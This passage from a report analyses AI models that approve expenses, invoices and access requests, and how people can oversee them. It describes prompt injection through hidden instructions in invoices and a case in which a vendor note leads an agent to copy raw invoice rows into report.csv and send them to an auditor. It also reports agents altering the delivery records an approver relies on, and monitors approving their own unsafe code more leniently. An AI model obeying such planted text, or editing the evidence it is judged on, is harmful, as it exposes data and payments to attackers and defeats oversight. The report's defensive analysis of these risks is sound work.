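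The records are less useful if the agent can change them, as the agent in Ji and colleagues' tests often did. A purchasing agent should therefore not have write access to the delivery records the approver relies on. If the agent supplies the order number, it can also direct the approver to a genuine order unrelated to the invoice. The workflow should therefore search for the order by supplier and check that no earlier invoice has used it.

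This fix doesn't work for the last row of the table, because reasons and intentions often exist only in the requester's explanation. The approver can still read the explanation but should be instructed to treat it as a claim, and the approval policy should specify which facts a good explanation can never replace.

### Instructions hidden in a document

The invoice comes from outside the company, which makes prompt injection possible. A language model receives the company's instructions and the invoice's text together and can't reliably tell them apart.

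Microsoft warns in its FAQ that images and documents can include "special and possibly hidden instructions" that might override the maker's own. A person who opens the document may see nothing unusual. The FAQ also lists invoices and applications from new vendors among the intended uses of AI approvals. In both cases, an outsider with a financial interest in the decision writes the document.

Microsoft's main technical defence is Azure AI Content Safety, a service that scans the model's output for harmful text and includes protection against prompt injection. According to the FAQ, the product mitigates most of the risks of images and documents, but some "require extra care from the prompt creator". Scanning for harmful text is unlikely to help much, because a successful attack produces the word "Approved" and a polite explanation.

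Microsoft also advises companies to send critical or ambiguous cases to a person. That works only if the person reviews cases the model has already approved. A successful attack produces a clear approval, so the case won't look ambiguous and the model won't escalate it. In Microsoft's expense example, an attacker would only need to keep the claim under the $5,000 limit.

A second model doesn't solve the problem either if it reads the same file, because the text that misled the purchasing agent into requesting the payment could also mislead the approver into allowing it. This, too, is a shared error, but someone has caused it on purpose.

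For invoices, a company can reduce the risk by separating reading from deciding. One model reads the document and fills in a few fixed fields, such as the supplier number, order number, date and total. Ordinary software checks their format. A rule or a second model then decides from those fields and the company's own records, without seeing the document. Text addressed to the approver can't pass through a field that accepts only a number. The attacker might still get the first model to enter a wrong total, but comparing it with the order should expose the error.

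This design gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. Each free-text field the company adds gives an attacker another way in. The design suits invoices better than contracts, where the decision depends on the exact wording.

### Permitted steps that break a rule together

Some requests look acceptable on their own but are harmful because of an earlier step in the workflow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with supplier invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile the invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

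The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver that sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Someone can spot the violation only by connecting the file with the rows it came from and with the user's original restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, in contrast to a local one, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient.

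Access requests can cause the same problem. An agent might request the right to register new suppliers on Monday and the right to release payments on Thursday. Each right is reasonable on its own, but an agent with both could register a supplier that doesn't exist and pay it. An AI approver that judges each request separately would approve both.

The researchers tested how much information reviewers need to notice such violations, using 80 human volunteers rather than models. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens to approve or reject 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate.

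| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

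The last screen showed reviewers, in a single statement, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this was a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Reorganising it may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rate of wrong approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised screen than with the log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both screens, wrongly approving 7 out of 30 requests with each. The volunteers were also unpaid, and half of their requests were harmful, far more than a company would normally see.

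The study doesn't show how well a model would do with the same screens. But a model, like a person, can't detect a cumulative violation from a request that leaves out the history.

The statement on the last screen depends on software that tracks where each file came from. The software records the agent's actions, not its descriptions of them, and every new file inherits the origins of all the files used to make it. Renaming the raw rows "report.csv" therefore doesn't hide where they came from. Before an important action, the software compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

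In a separate test without people, this monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. When it automatically blocked every action it labelled a violation or "unknown", one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 harmful runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

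The monitor's most important component was its memory, the record of earlier steps. It found 69 of 80 cumulative violations with the record and only 16 without it. When it received only part of the record, it found 51, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7 percent. Incomplete records are likely to be the main obstacle in practice, because a company's records are rarely as complete as those in the test.

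Giving a model reviewer the agent's entire transcript would expose it to the explanations and outside text that Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. A structured record of who did what to which file provides the history with much less of that material. For access rights, a company can use an even simpler check, such as a fixed list of combinations of rights that no single person or agent may hold.

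### The argument for a separate reviewer

An approver model can share the agent's errors and be misled by its evidence, but there are still reasons to use one instead of telling the agent to check its own work. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the agent's training pushes it to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the proposed action should go ahead, and gains nothing from finishing the task. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve, because its decisions are separate from the rest of the agent's work.

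Models can be too lenient when they check their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions in different settings. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work than when it appeared in a new conversation. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve unsafe code that a model had written after following hidden instructions.

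The bias was strongest for bad work, where it does the most damage. In one coding test, the model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but only 89 percent of the time when it rated a solution in the same reply where it wrote it. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the same model can serve as agent and approver without much of this particular bias, as long as the approval happens in a new conversation.

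Song found almost no difference between reviews in the original session and in a fresh one, which seems to contradict this. A likely explanation is that Song planted the errors in separate sessions, so the model hadn't made them itself in the conversation where it reviewed the work. Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly when models judged what they had just produced.

AI stages in Copilot Studio already run separately from the agent that submits the request. A maker loses this protection if they ask the purchasing agent to confirm at the end of its work that the payment complies with the policy, and then treat the answer as an approval. The agent's check may still catch some mistakes before submission, but a separate approver should make the decision without seeing the result of that check.

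Developers still have a reason to make a separate reviewer lenient, because customers use it to be interrupted less often. Anthropic, for example, let auto mode miss more actions it should have blocked in order to block fewer overall. A company that judges the reviewer mainly by how many requests it clears will also push it toward approval, even though the reviewer, unlike the agent, isn't tasked with getting a particular invoice paid.

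## What do people still oversee when they see only escalations?

Whichever model does the approving, it also decides which requests a person sees. If the model is unsure about a request, it can pass it to a manager, but if it confidently approves a bad one, nobody looks at it. Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense claims a year and should refuse 100 of them. Its AI approver sorts them like this:

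| Model's decision | Claims | Claims the company should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,400 | 30 |
| Escalated | 540 | 30 |
| Rejected | 60 | 40 |

A manager who decides all 540 escalated claims correctly catches 30 bad ones. The model rejected another 40, so the company stops 70 of the 100 bad claims. Better training or more time for the manager can't raise that figure, because the other 30 never reach her. She also can't tell from her own work that they exist, since all her decisions were correct. A fixed rule that sends her every claim above $5,000 would help with large claims, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

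These numbers are invented, but a hospital tool shows how long such a gap can go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could work out its miss rate. They still treated the patients it gave no alert for, whereas nobody looks at an expense claim after an AI approver has accepted it.

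### Who complains

In the example, the model also wrongly rejected 20 claims. Those 20 employees know they weren't reimbursed, and perhaps 15 of them complain. The employees who benefited from the 30 wrong approvals have no reason to complain, and some may not know that their claim broke a rule. The company therefore hears about 15 of the 20 wrong rejections and none of the 30 wrong approvals.

An administrator who relies on complaints will conclude that the model is too strict. If she loosens the policy, complaints will fall, which looks like an improvement, but wrong approvals will rise. Corrections by human approvers are just as one-sided, because managers can overrule the model only on claims that reach them. A company that revises its policy in response to those corrections learns nothing about the claims the model approved alone.

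People sometimes notice wrong approvals later. A department head may find a strange charge in her budget, or a database owner may see an unfamiliar name on the list of users. Some wrong rejections also stay hidden, because an employee who is refused a $12 taxi fare may decide that it isn't worth an argument. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens with AI approvers.

### When a request should go to a person

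A company can work out which requests are worth a person's time. Let q be the probability that a request should be refused, L the loss from a wrong approval, M the cost of a wrong rejection and R the cost of a human review. If the human reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- qL for approving the request,
- (1 − q)M for rejecting it,
- R for escalating it.

Approving is cheaper than escalating when qL < R, i.e. when q < R/L. Rejecting is cheaper than escalating when (1 − q)M < R, i.e. when q > 1 − R/M. With L = $5,000, M = $100 and R = $15, the model should approve a request when q is below 15/5,000 = 0.3 percent, reject it when q is above 1 − 15/100 = 85 percent, and escalate it in between.

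The lower limit is stricter than most people would guess, because approving a request with a 1 percent chance of being bad costs $50 on average, more than three times the cost of a review. At these prices, the 30 wrong approvals in the example cost the company $150,000. The 20 wrong rejections cost $2,000 but account for all of the complaints.

The limits depend on how much a wrong approval costs. If it costs only $40, as it might with a taxi fare, the model should approve any claim with less than a 37.5 percent chance of being bad. This is a good argument for letting software settle small claims, but it doesn't account for the possibility that employees will notice and submit more of them.

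In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a machine that recognises printed characters should decline to decide. Researchers still call declining the "reject option", although here it means escalating a request, not rejecting it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It proves that, if a model's confidence is accurate, the model should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. In the example, that threshold is 99.7 percent for an approval and 85 percent for a rejection.

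Companies can apply this rule only roughly in Copilot Studio and ServiceNow, because neither product's documentation describes a configurable confidence threshold. A limit on the amount is a crude substitute, since it reflects L but not q.

### When the model is too confident

The rule works only if the estimate of q is right. If the model puts q at 0.2 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, it approves the request because its estimate is below the limit of 0.3 percent. It calculates an expected loss of $10, but the true expected loss is $250, and a review would have cost $15. Over 1,000 such requests, the model makes about 50 wrong approvals, which cost the company about $250,000. Having a person review all the requests would have cost $15,000, and rejecting them all would have cost $95,000.

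Excessive caution costs much less. If the model estimates 5 percent and the true figure is 0.2 percent, it escalates the request for $15 when approving it would have cost $10 on average. That wastes $5 per request, compared with $235 for overconfidence in this example. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises costs, but a company with these costs should worry far more about overconfidence.

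A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 5 in 100 of the requests it rates at 5 percent risk should turn out to be bad. Jung, Brahman and Choi measured calibration in *Trust or Escalate* (2024) for models that judged which of two texts people would prefer. GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models, agreed with the human majority on 72 percent of one set of pairs. Its confidence was generally too high, and differed from its rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average.

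The researchers improved on this in two steps. First, they had the model imitate five different people, using examples of real people's preferences, and treated the agreement among the imitations as its confidence. This reduced the average gap to below 10 points. Second, they used about 500 cases that people had already judged to decide how much confidence to require. They started with a very strict requirement and relaxed it as long as the rate of disagreement with people, plus a margin for chance, stayed below a chosen limit.

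In a test with summaries, the target was 90 percent agreement with people on the cases the models decided. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value met this target in only 42 percent of 1,000 trials, each with a different random split of the data. The new method, which used GPT-4 and two weaker models, met it in 91 percent, as intended, but left about 44 percent of the cases undecided. A company that wanted a similar guarantee might have to send far more requests to people than vendors' advertisements suggest.

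Even that guarantee would be too weak for the example above, where the model should approve a request only if its risk is below 0.3 percent. If the model made no errors on 500 accepted test cases, the researchers' formula would only show with 90 percent confidence that its error rate was below about 0.46 percent. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test cases. It held up when the researchers tried it on texts from unfamiliar models, but employees can learn what the approver accepts and change how they write their claims.

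That paper tested old models, but newer ones have similar problems. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated it. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case.

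An average can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80 percent overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but for individual types of case it ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on some loans, to 27 points too high, on some Wikipedia comments. An AI approver with the same pattern might escalate harmless travel claims and approve bad invoices without escalating them.

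The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its decisions when it had a 53 percent chance of being right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still escalated about half when its chance was 91 percent. Switching models can therefore sharply change the number of escalations too.

Telling a model how serious errors are can help it decide when to escalate. When researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, it made the right choice in 87.1 percent of cases, up from 64.7 percent. After special training, a small Qwen model made the right choice almost every time. But the researchers had told both models how accurate a prediction was likely to be for each type of case. Without those estimates, the trained model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84 percent. It had learned the calculation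 but still couldn't judge its own accuracy. A company could supply estimates for each type of request if it has checked enough of the model's past decisions.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) tests an inexpensive judge that passes uncertain decisions to a stronger model. Swapping the order of the two answers it was comparing changed its decision on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its confidence was 90 percent or more on only 3 of those. Low confidence can therefore identify many of the decisions that might change on a second try. However, all the language models tested did little better than chance on prose without a reference answer, and they were still confident. An employee's explanation of why a trip was necessary also has no reference answer, so a model may be confident but wrong about it too.

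A correction to a model's confidence that works for one kind of request may not work for another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier research on the confidence of model judges hadn't tested whether a simple correction fitted on one task carries over to a different one. A company shouldn't apply a correction fitted on expense claims to requests for access rights until it has tested whether the correction carries over on its own requests.

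### The person who receives the escalations

The escalation rule assumed a reviewer who is always right. Suppose instead that she approves every good request but catches only a share c of the bad ones. Escalating then costs R + q(1 − c)L, because some bad requests get past her. Approving is cheapest when q < R/(cL), and rejecting is cheapest when q > (M − R)/(M + (1 − c)L), as long as the second limit is above the first.

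With the same prices and a reviewer who catches half of the bad requests, the range in which escalation is cheapest shrinks from 0.3–85 percent to 0.6–3.3 percent. Above 3.3 percent, the company does better to let the model reject the request, because the reviewer might approve it. If she catches less than about 15 percent of bad requests, escalation is never the cheapest option. The paid testers in Anthropic's study, who blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, would fall below that threshold. A manager may catch far more, but few companies are likely to have measured how many their managers catch.

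A reviewer's record on ordinary claims is a poor guide to her accuracy on escalated ones, because a model that escalates well sends her the hard cases. Jung and colleagues asked several people to judge the same pairs of texts. On average, 90 percent of people sided with the majority on pairs that the models had decided, compared with 82 percent on pairs that the models had left undecided. This suggests that the models chose well which pairs to leave undecided, but also that the people who received those pairs would disagree with each other more often.

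A reviewer's attention is limited too. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as she checks an AI agent's actions. A model scored 125 actions for risk, and the simulation escalated those above a chosen score. The reviewer catches every dangerous action she reviews up to a certain number of reviews, her capacity. Each further review lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

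| Capacity (reviews before fatigue) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the share of escalated actions rises, safety first improves and then declines. At first, the reviewer catches dangerous actions that would otherwise go through. Beyond some point, the added escalations are mostly harmless, and reviewing them tires her before she reaches the remaining dangerous ones.

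Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation rather than an experiment with people. The decline follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires and never recovers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. Many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting because the actions were deliberately difficult and the model scored them poorly. Escalating 64 percent of requests is therefore not a suitable target. The simulation is more useful as a reminder that harmless requests also use up reviewers' attention. A company can raise review capacity by adding reviewers or spreading the work over more days.

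### What the reviewer sees with the request

Reviewers also tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of real products, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

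Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

In workflows like Inogic's, a manager receives the invoices that the model has rejected. She knows the model's answer before she looks at the invoice, so she may confirm a wrong rejection that she would have overturned on her own. A company could hide the model's decision until she has recorded her first impression. That would take her longer, so it makes most sense for expensive or disputed requests.

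A model can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in the UK examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but the same thing could easily happen with an expense claim. Suppose the model escalates a claim because the taxi receipt is blurred. The manager asks for a better photo, gets one and approves the claim, without noticing that it includes the same hotel bill twice.

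When the model can't decide, the reviewer has no answer to copy. A note saying that the AI reached no decision, like ServiceNow's, might make her read more carefully, or she might assume that the only problem was a bad scan. No experiment seems to have tested which happens. A company could find out by removing the note from a random half of such requests and comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each half.

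Reviewers may also lose some of their skill over time. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. Differences in the patients or the season may explain part of this drop. This study is the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez found.

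Approvers who see only escalations keep practising on hard cases but rarely see ordinary ones. A manager who no longer sees routine hotel bills may forget what a normal price looks like, which she needs to know to recognise an unusual one. Giving her some routine claims to decide without the model's help might preserve that knowledge.

### Breast-cancer screening with AI triage

Breast-cancer screening offers unusually good evidence about letting AI decide how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The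 software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group, with no increase in false alarms. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12 percent fewer missed cancers, but the result is compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore shows that the AI group did not do much worse on this measure, but not that it did better.

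These results are impressive, but they don't show that AI can replace human approvers, because every mammogram in the trial had at least one human reader. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent had one reader, which leaves about 10 percent with two. That makes roughly 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of 45 percent, which is close to the 44 percent that the trial reported. The reduction therefore came from removing the second reader, whereas an AI approver that decides alone removes the only one.

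A Spanish study comes closer to that arrangement. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the study, which compared standard reading by two radiologists with a strategy in which software cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, in 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists left about two thirds of the mammograms unread. Screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but called back 5.5 percent of the women for further tests instead of 4.8 percent. The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cancers were in the unread mammograms, and finding that out would take a follow-up like MASAI's.

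*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined old mammograms and found that if radiologists had skipped every one with an AI score of 5 or less, they would have had 54 percent fewer to read and would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found. The sample contained unusually many cancers, so the figures don't translate directly to ordinary screening, but a health service can use numbers like these to decide whether the time saved is worth the missed cancers. Even in this well-studied field, it is unclear how to choose the score below which no radiologist reads the mammogram, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

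Missed cases are also easier to find in cancer screening than in approvals. A missed cancer often causes symptoms later, and doctors record the diagnosis, so researchers can go back and count the misses. When a company pays for a private dinner as a business expense, there is usually no later record that shows the mistake.

### Attention and responsibility

The case for escalation is that people have limited attention and should use it where it does the most good. Turan compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In the second, the reviewer is probably clicking "Approve" without reading by the three-hundredth harmless request, even though that system seems safer. In the expense example, the manager finds one bad claim in every 18 that the model escalates. If she read the claims that the model approved, she would find one in every 313, and it would be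 hard to stay alert for that long.

The objection is that people remain answerable for decisions they never saw. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks imagines an AI agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. The next morning, a colleague reads the log and assumes all is well. The log omits three other changes the agent made, because nothing required the agent to flag them. He writes that small delegations can add up to something "nobody explicitly signed off on". This is a vendor's opinion with an invented example. He wants people to evaluate the results and check that the system stayed within its limits, rather than approve every action.

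Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because some decisions depend on information that the request doesn't contain, such as how much risk the user is willing to accept. No model can supply that information, however capable it is. The argument is sound, but it supports escalation only if the model recognises that something is missing. If the model guesses and approves the request, the request never reaches the person who has the information.

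Both sides are right, but about different requests. Escalation can improve decisions on the 540 claims that reach the manager, and it's fair to hold her responsible for those, but not for the 30 wrong approvals among the other claims, even if the workflow lists her as the approver for travel expenses. Whoever chose the model, wrote the approval policy and decided which claims could skip a person is responsible for those. The company should name that person before the first automatic approval, regardless of what the law requires, and give them the time and authority to check a sample of the approved claims. Without these checks, that person would know no more about the 30 wrong approvals than the manager does.

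## How can an organisation check the approvals that no person saw?

To find the 30 wrong approvals in the expense example, someone would have to search the 9,400 claims the model approved. A company can start checking before launch, when the model's decisions don't take effect and its mistakes do no harm.

### Trial runs on past requests

Microsoft advises companies to test AI approvals on historical data before going live. A company might take 1,000 expense claims that people decided last year, give each one to the AI approver and record the answer without acting on it. The result could look like this:

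| | People approved | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model approved | 930 | 10 |
| Model rejected | 30 | 30 |

The model's decisions match people's on 96 percent of the claims, but it approves 10 of the 40 claims that people refused. Those 10 are the most urgent to examine.

The model should receive only what was available when the claim arrived. If the file still contains the manager's decision or a comment such as "fine by me", the model may copy it. The company should also run each claim several times to find decisions that change between runs.

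Past human decisions are an imperfect standard. A manager may have approved a claim without reading it, or refused one because of something the employee told her on the phone. The policy may have changed since then, and careful people sometimes disagree. A reviewer should therefore decide the 40 disputed claims again, without knowing which answer came from the model. She should also check a random sample of the 930 claims that both approved. If managers used to approve private dinners and the model does the same, those claims are among the 930 and are wrongly counted as correct.

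*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) replayed 271,035 past human decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions. It tested two ways to skip a review, which were reusing an earlier decision on a matching request and applying a fixed rule. Both are simpler than using a language model as the approver, which the study didn't test. For code changes, the two together would have skipped 8.5 percent of reviews and differed from the human decision in about 1 percent of the skipped cases.

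Translations went much worse. One rule let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed some automatic checks, but people had edited roughly 63 percent of the passages it added to the skipped set. The researchers call the rule unsafe, but warn that disagreement is "not a measure of correctness". A keyword search through all 25,004 disagreements in skipped translation reviews linked only 13.8 percent to clumsy phrasing, word order or terminology. The rest remain unexplained, and some of those edits may have been a matter of taste. A company with a similar result should read a good number of the disputed cases before deciding whether the model or the old decisions were wrong.

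### How much a random sample can show

After launch, a company can check an audit sample, a random selection of automatic decisions that a person reviews afterwards. Suppose the model approves 10,000 requests in a year, and a reviewer checks 300 of them and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the approvals is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, and smaller when p is higher. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of its approvals, or about 100 of the 10,000, are wrong.

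If a reviewer checks n approvals and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A bound of 0.1 percent would therefore take about 3,000 checks without an error. Here about 2,600 would be enough, because the sample would be a large part of the 10,000 approvals. If the reviewer finds one wrong approval among 300, the bound is about 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent if there were none.

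In the expense example, a sample of 300 would contain one of the 30 wrong approvals on average, and about 38 percent of such samples would contain none. An audit could therefore find no errors and miss $150,000 in losses, at the $5,000 per wrong approval assumed earlier.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong approval. If she catches only half, the bound doubles to 2 percent. She needs more time than an ordinary approver and more evidence, including delivery records and the employee's other claims. It also helps to mix some rejected requests into her sample and hide the model's decisions, so that she can't assume the model approved every request she sees.

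### Large and irreversible requests

A simple random sample consists mostly of small requests, because most requests are small. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 approvals are for purchases averaging $4,000, and the other 9,500 average $100. The table compares two ways to allocate 300 checks, assuming that the reviewer finds no errors.

| Checks | Small requests that could be wrong | Large requests that could be wrong | Money at stake |
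|---|---|---|---|
| 285 small, 15 large (typical random sample) | Up to 100 | Up to 90 | $370,000 |
| 150 small, 150 large | Up to 190 | Up to 10 | $59,000 |

Each count is a separate 95 percent bound, so adding them gives only a rough total. But by moving 135 checks to the large requests, the company clearly learns much more about where its money could be going, and only a little less about the small requests.

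The company then has to weight the results. If the reviewer finds three errors among the 150 large requests and none among the small ones, the error rate is 1 percent in the sample and 2 percent among the large requests. But large requests make up only 5 percent of all approvals, so the estimated error rate for the whole year is 5 percent of 2 percent, or 0.1 percent.

The amount is a poor guide to the risk of some requests, such as those for administrator rights, which cost nothing to grant. If a company lets a model approve such requests at all, it should check every approval. It should also check every claim in Copilot Studio that the model labelled "Analysis failed" but the workflow still approved.

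Reviewers can also check requests that look suspicious, such as several claims just below a limit. This will probably find more errors per hour than random checks, but it can't show how common errors are. The company should keep the two sets of results separate.

### Planted requests

Random checks are inefficient for studying rare mistakes, because nearly every request in the sample is fine. A company can instead plant test requests with known answers. Anthropic did something similar when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session.

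Suppose the company submits 60 test claims that the approver should refuse. In the expense example, the model approved 30 of 100 bad claims, so it would approve about 18 of these if they were equally hard. The problem would be obvious after 60 tests, whereas an audit of 300 real approvals could easily have missed it.

Planted requests measure the share of bad requests that the model approves, while the audit sample measures the share of its approvals that are bad. An approver that misses 30 percent of bad claims does little damage if employees submit only two bad claims a year.

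Planted requests also test only what their author thought of, so wrong approvals found in the audit make good additions. A useful set might include a duplicate hotel bill, an invoice for goods that never arrived, a receipt with hidden instructions, an unreadable file and an amount one cent over a limit. Each bad request should have a nearly identical good one, because otherwise an approver that refused everything would get a perfect score.

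The planted requests should pass through the whole workflow, and someone has to stop the payment at the end and remove the test entries from the accounts. The list of planted requests should be kept by someone who doesn't write the approval instructions. Otherwise the writer could adjust the instructions until the model passes all 60, and the score would no longer show how the model will do on new requests.

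### Testing again after a change

A good result applies only to the version that the company tested, so the company needs to repeat the tests and restart the audit count after every change to the model, the instructions or the policy document. If the model changes in July, 300 checks that found no errors in the spring are weak evidence about approvals in the autumn.

Vendors sometimes change the model themselves. Microsoft warns that the versions of the models behind its prompts "might change". Copilot Studio agents that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began moving to newer models automatically on 30 May 2026, after a month in which the agents' makers could test the replacements, according to a notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In *Model Update* (2026), Moveworks told customers of its agent-building tool that it had already replaced two models, and labelled the change "No Action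 Required". That label was probably meant to reassure customers that nothing would stop working, but the owner of an AI approver still has to check whether the new model approves the same requests.

These notices don't mention approval stages, and Microsoft doesn't describe how it replaces the models used in them. The safest course is to rerun the tests every month, even if nobody has announced a change.

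The company should compare the old and new versions request by request. Even if each approves 400 of 500 test requests, the new version may have approved 20 that the old one refused and refused 20 that the old one approved. Some of these differences will be ordinary variation between runs, so it helps to know how often the old version's decisions changed when it was run again on the same requests.

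Microsoft's test hub, a preview tool, runs a prompt on a saved set of cases, calculates an accuracy score and keeps the results of earlier runs. Makers can upload cases, have a model write them, or import recent activity. The "Response quality" scoring method covers clarity, helpfulness and tone, so a polite and well-explained wrong approval could pass. "Response matches" looks for particular words or meanings and is better suited to a test with a known answer. Microsoft's description of the tool covers prompts but doesn't mention approval stages, so a maker may have to copy the stage's instructions into an ordinary prompt, which might behave differently.

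### What to keep about each decision

An auditor who finds a strange approval in March needs to know what happened in October. A useful record holds five things:

- the evidence that the approver received, including the files
- the version of the approval policy and instructions
- the exact version of the model
- the decision and stated reasons
- the exact action approved, such as the amount and the bank account

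An auditor needs the evidence behind an approval to tell whether the model misread a receipt or the receipt was forged. She also needs to know which version of the rules applied at the time, so she can tell whether the model broke the rules or followed ones that have since changed.

Neither Copilot Studio nor ServiceNow documents a record with all five.

| | Copilot Studio | ServiceNow Intelligent Approvals |
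|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Text inputs, but perhaps not images or documents | No saved copy described |
| Policy version | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model | Name, but no version listed | Not listed |
| Decision and reasons | Yes | Yes, in the approval record and comment |
| Exact action approved | Not listed | The approval belongs to a request, but ServiceNow doesn't describe a fixed copy of it |

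Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the log keeps the images and documents that the model received. Its guide to AI approvals describes the log's input as the text, document or image given to the model. But according to Microsoft's *Administer AI Builder*, a guide to the component that runs these prompts, images and documents "aren't persisted" after the model has used them. Microsoft's *Monitor AI Builder models and prompts activity* explains that the log shows only the word "Image" or "Document" in their place. A maker can check what the log keeps by opening an old run. Until then, the company should store its own copy of every receipt, because an auditor may otherwise have no receipt to check the model's reasons against.

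Recording the model's version is feasible. Microsoft includes the model's name, version and provider in a different audit log for Copilot conversations, but doesn't mention approval stages there.

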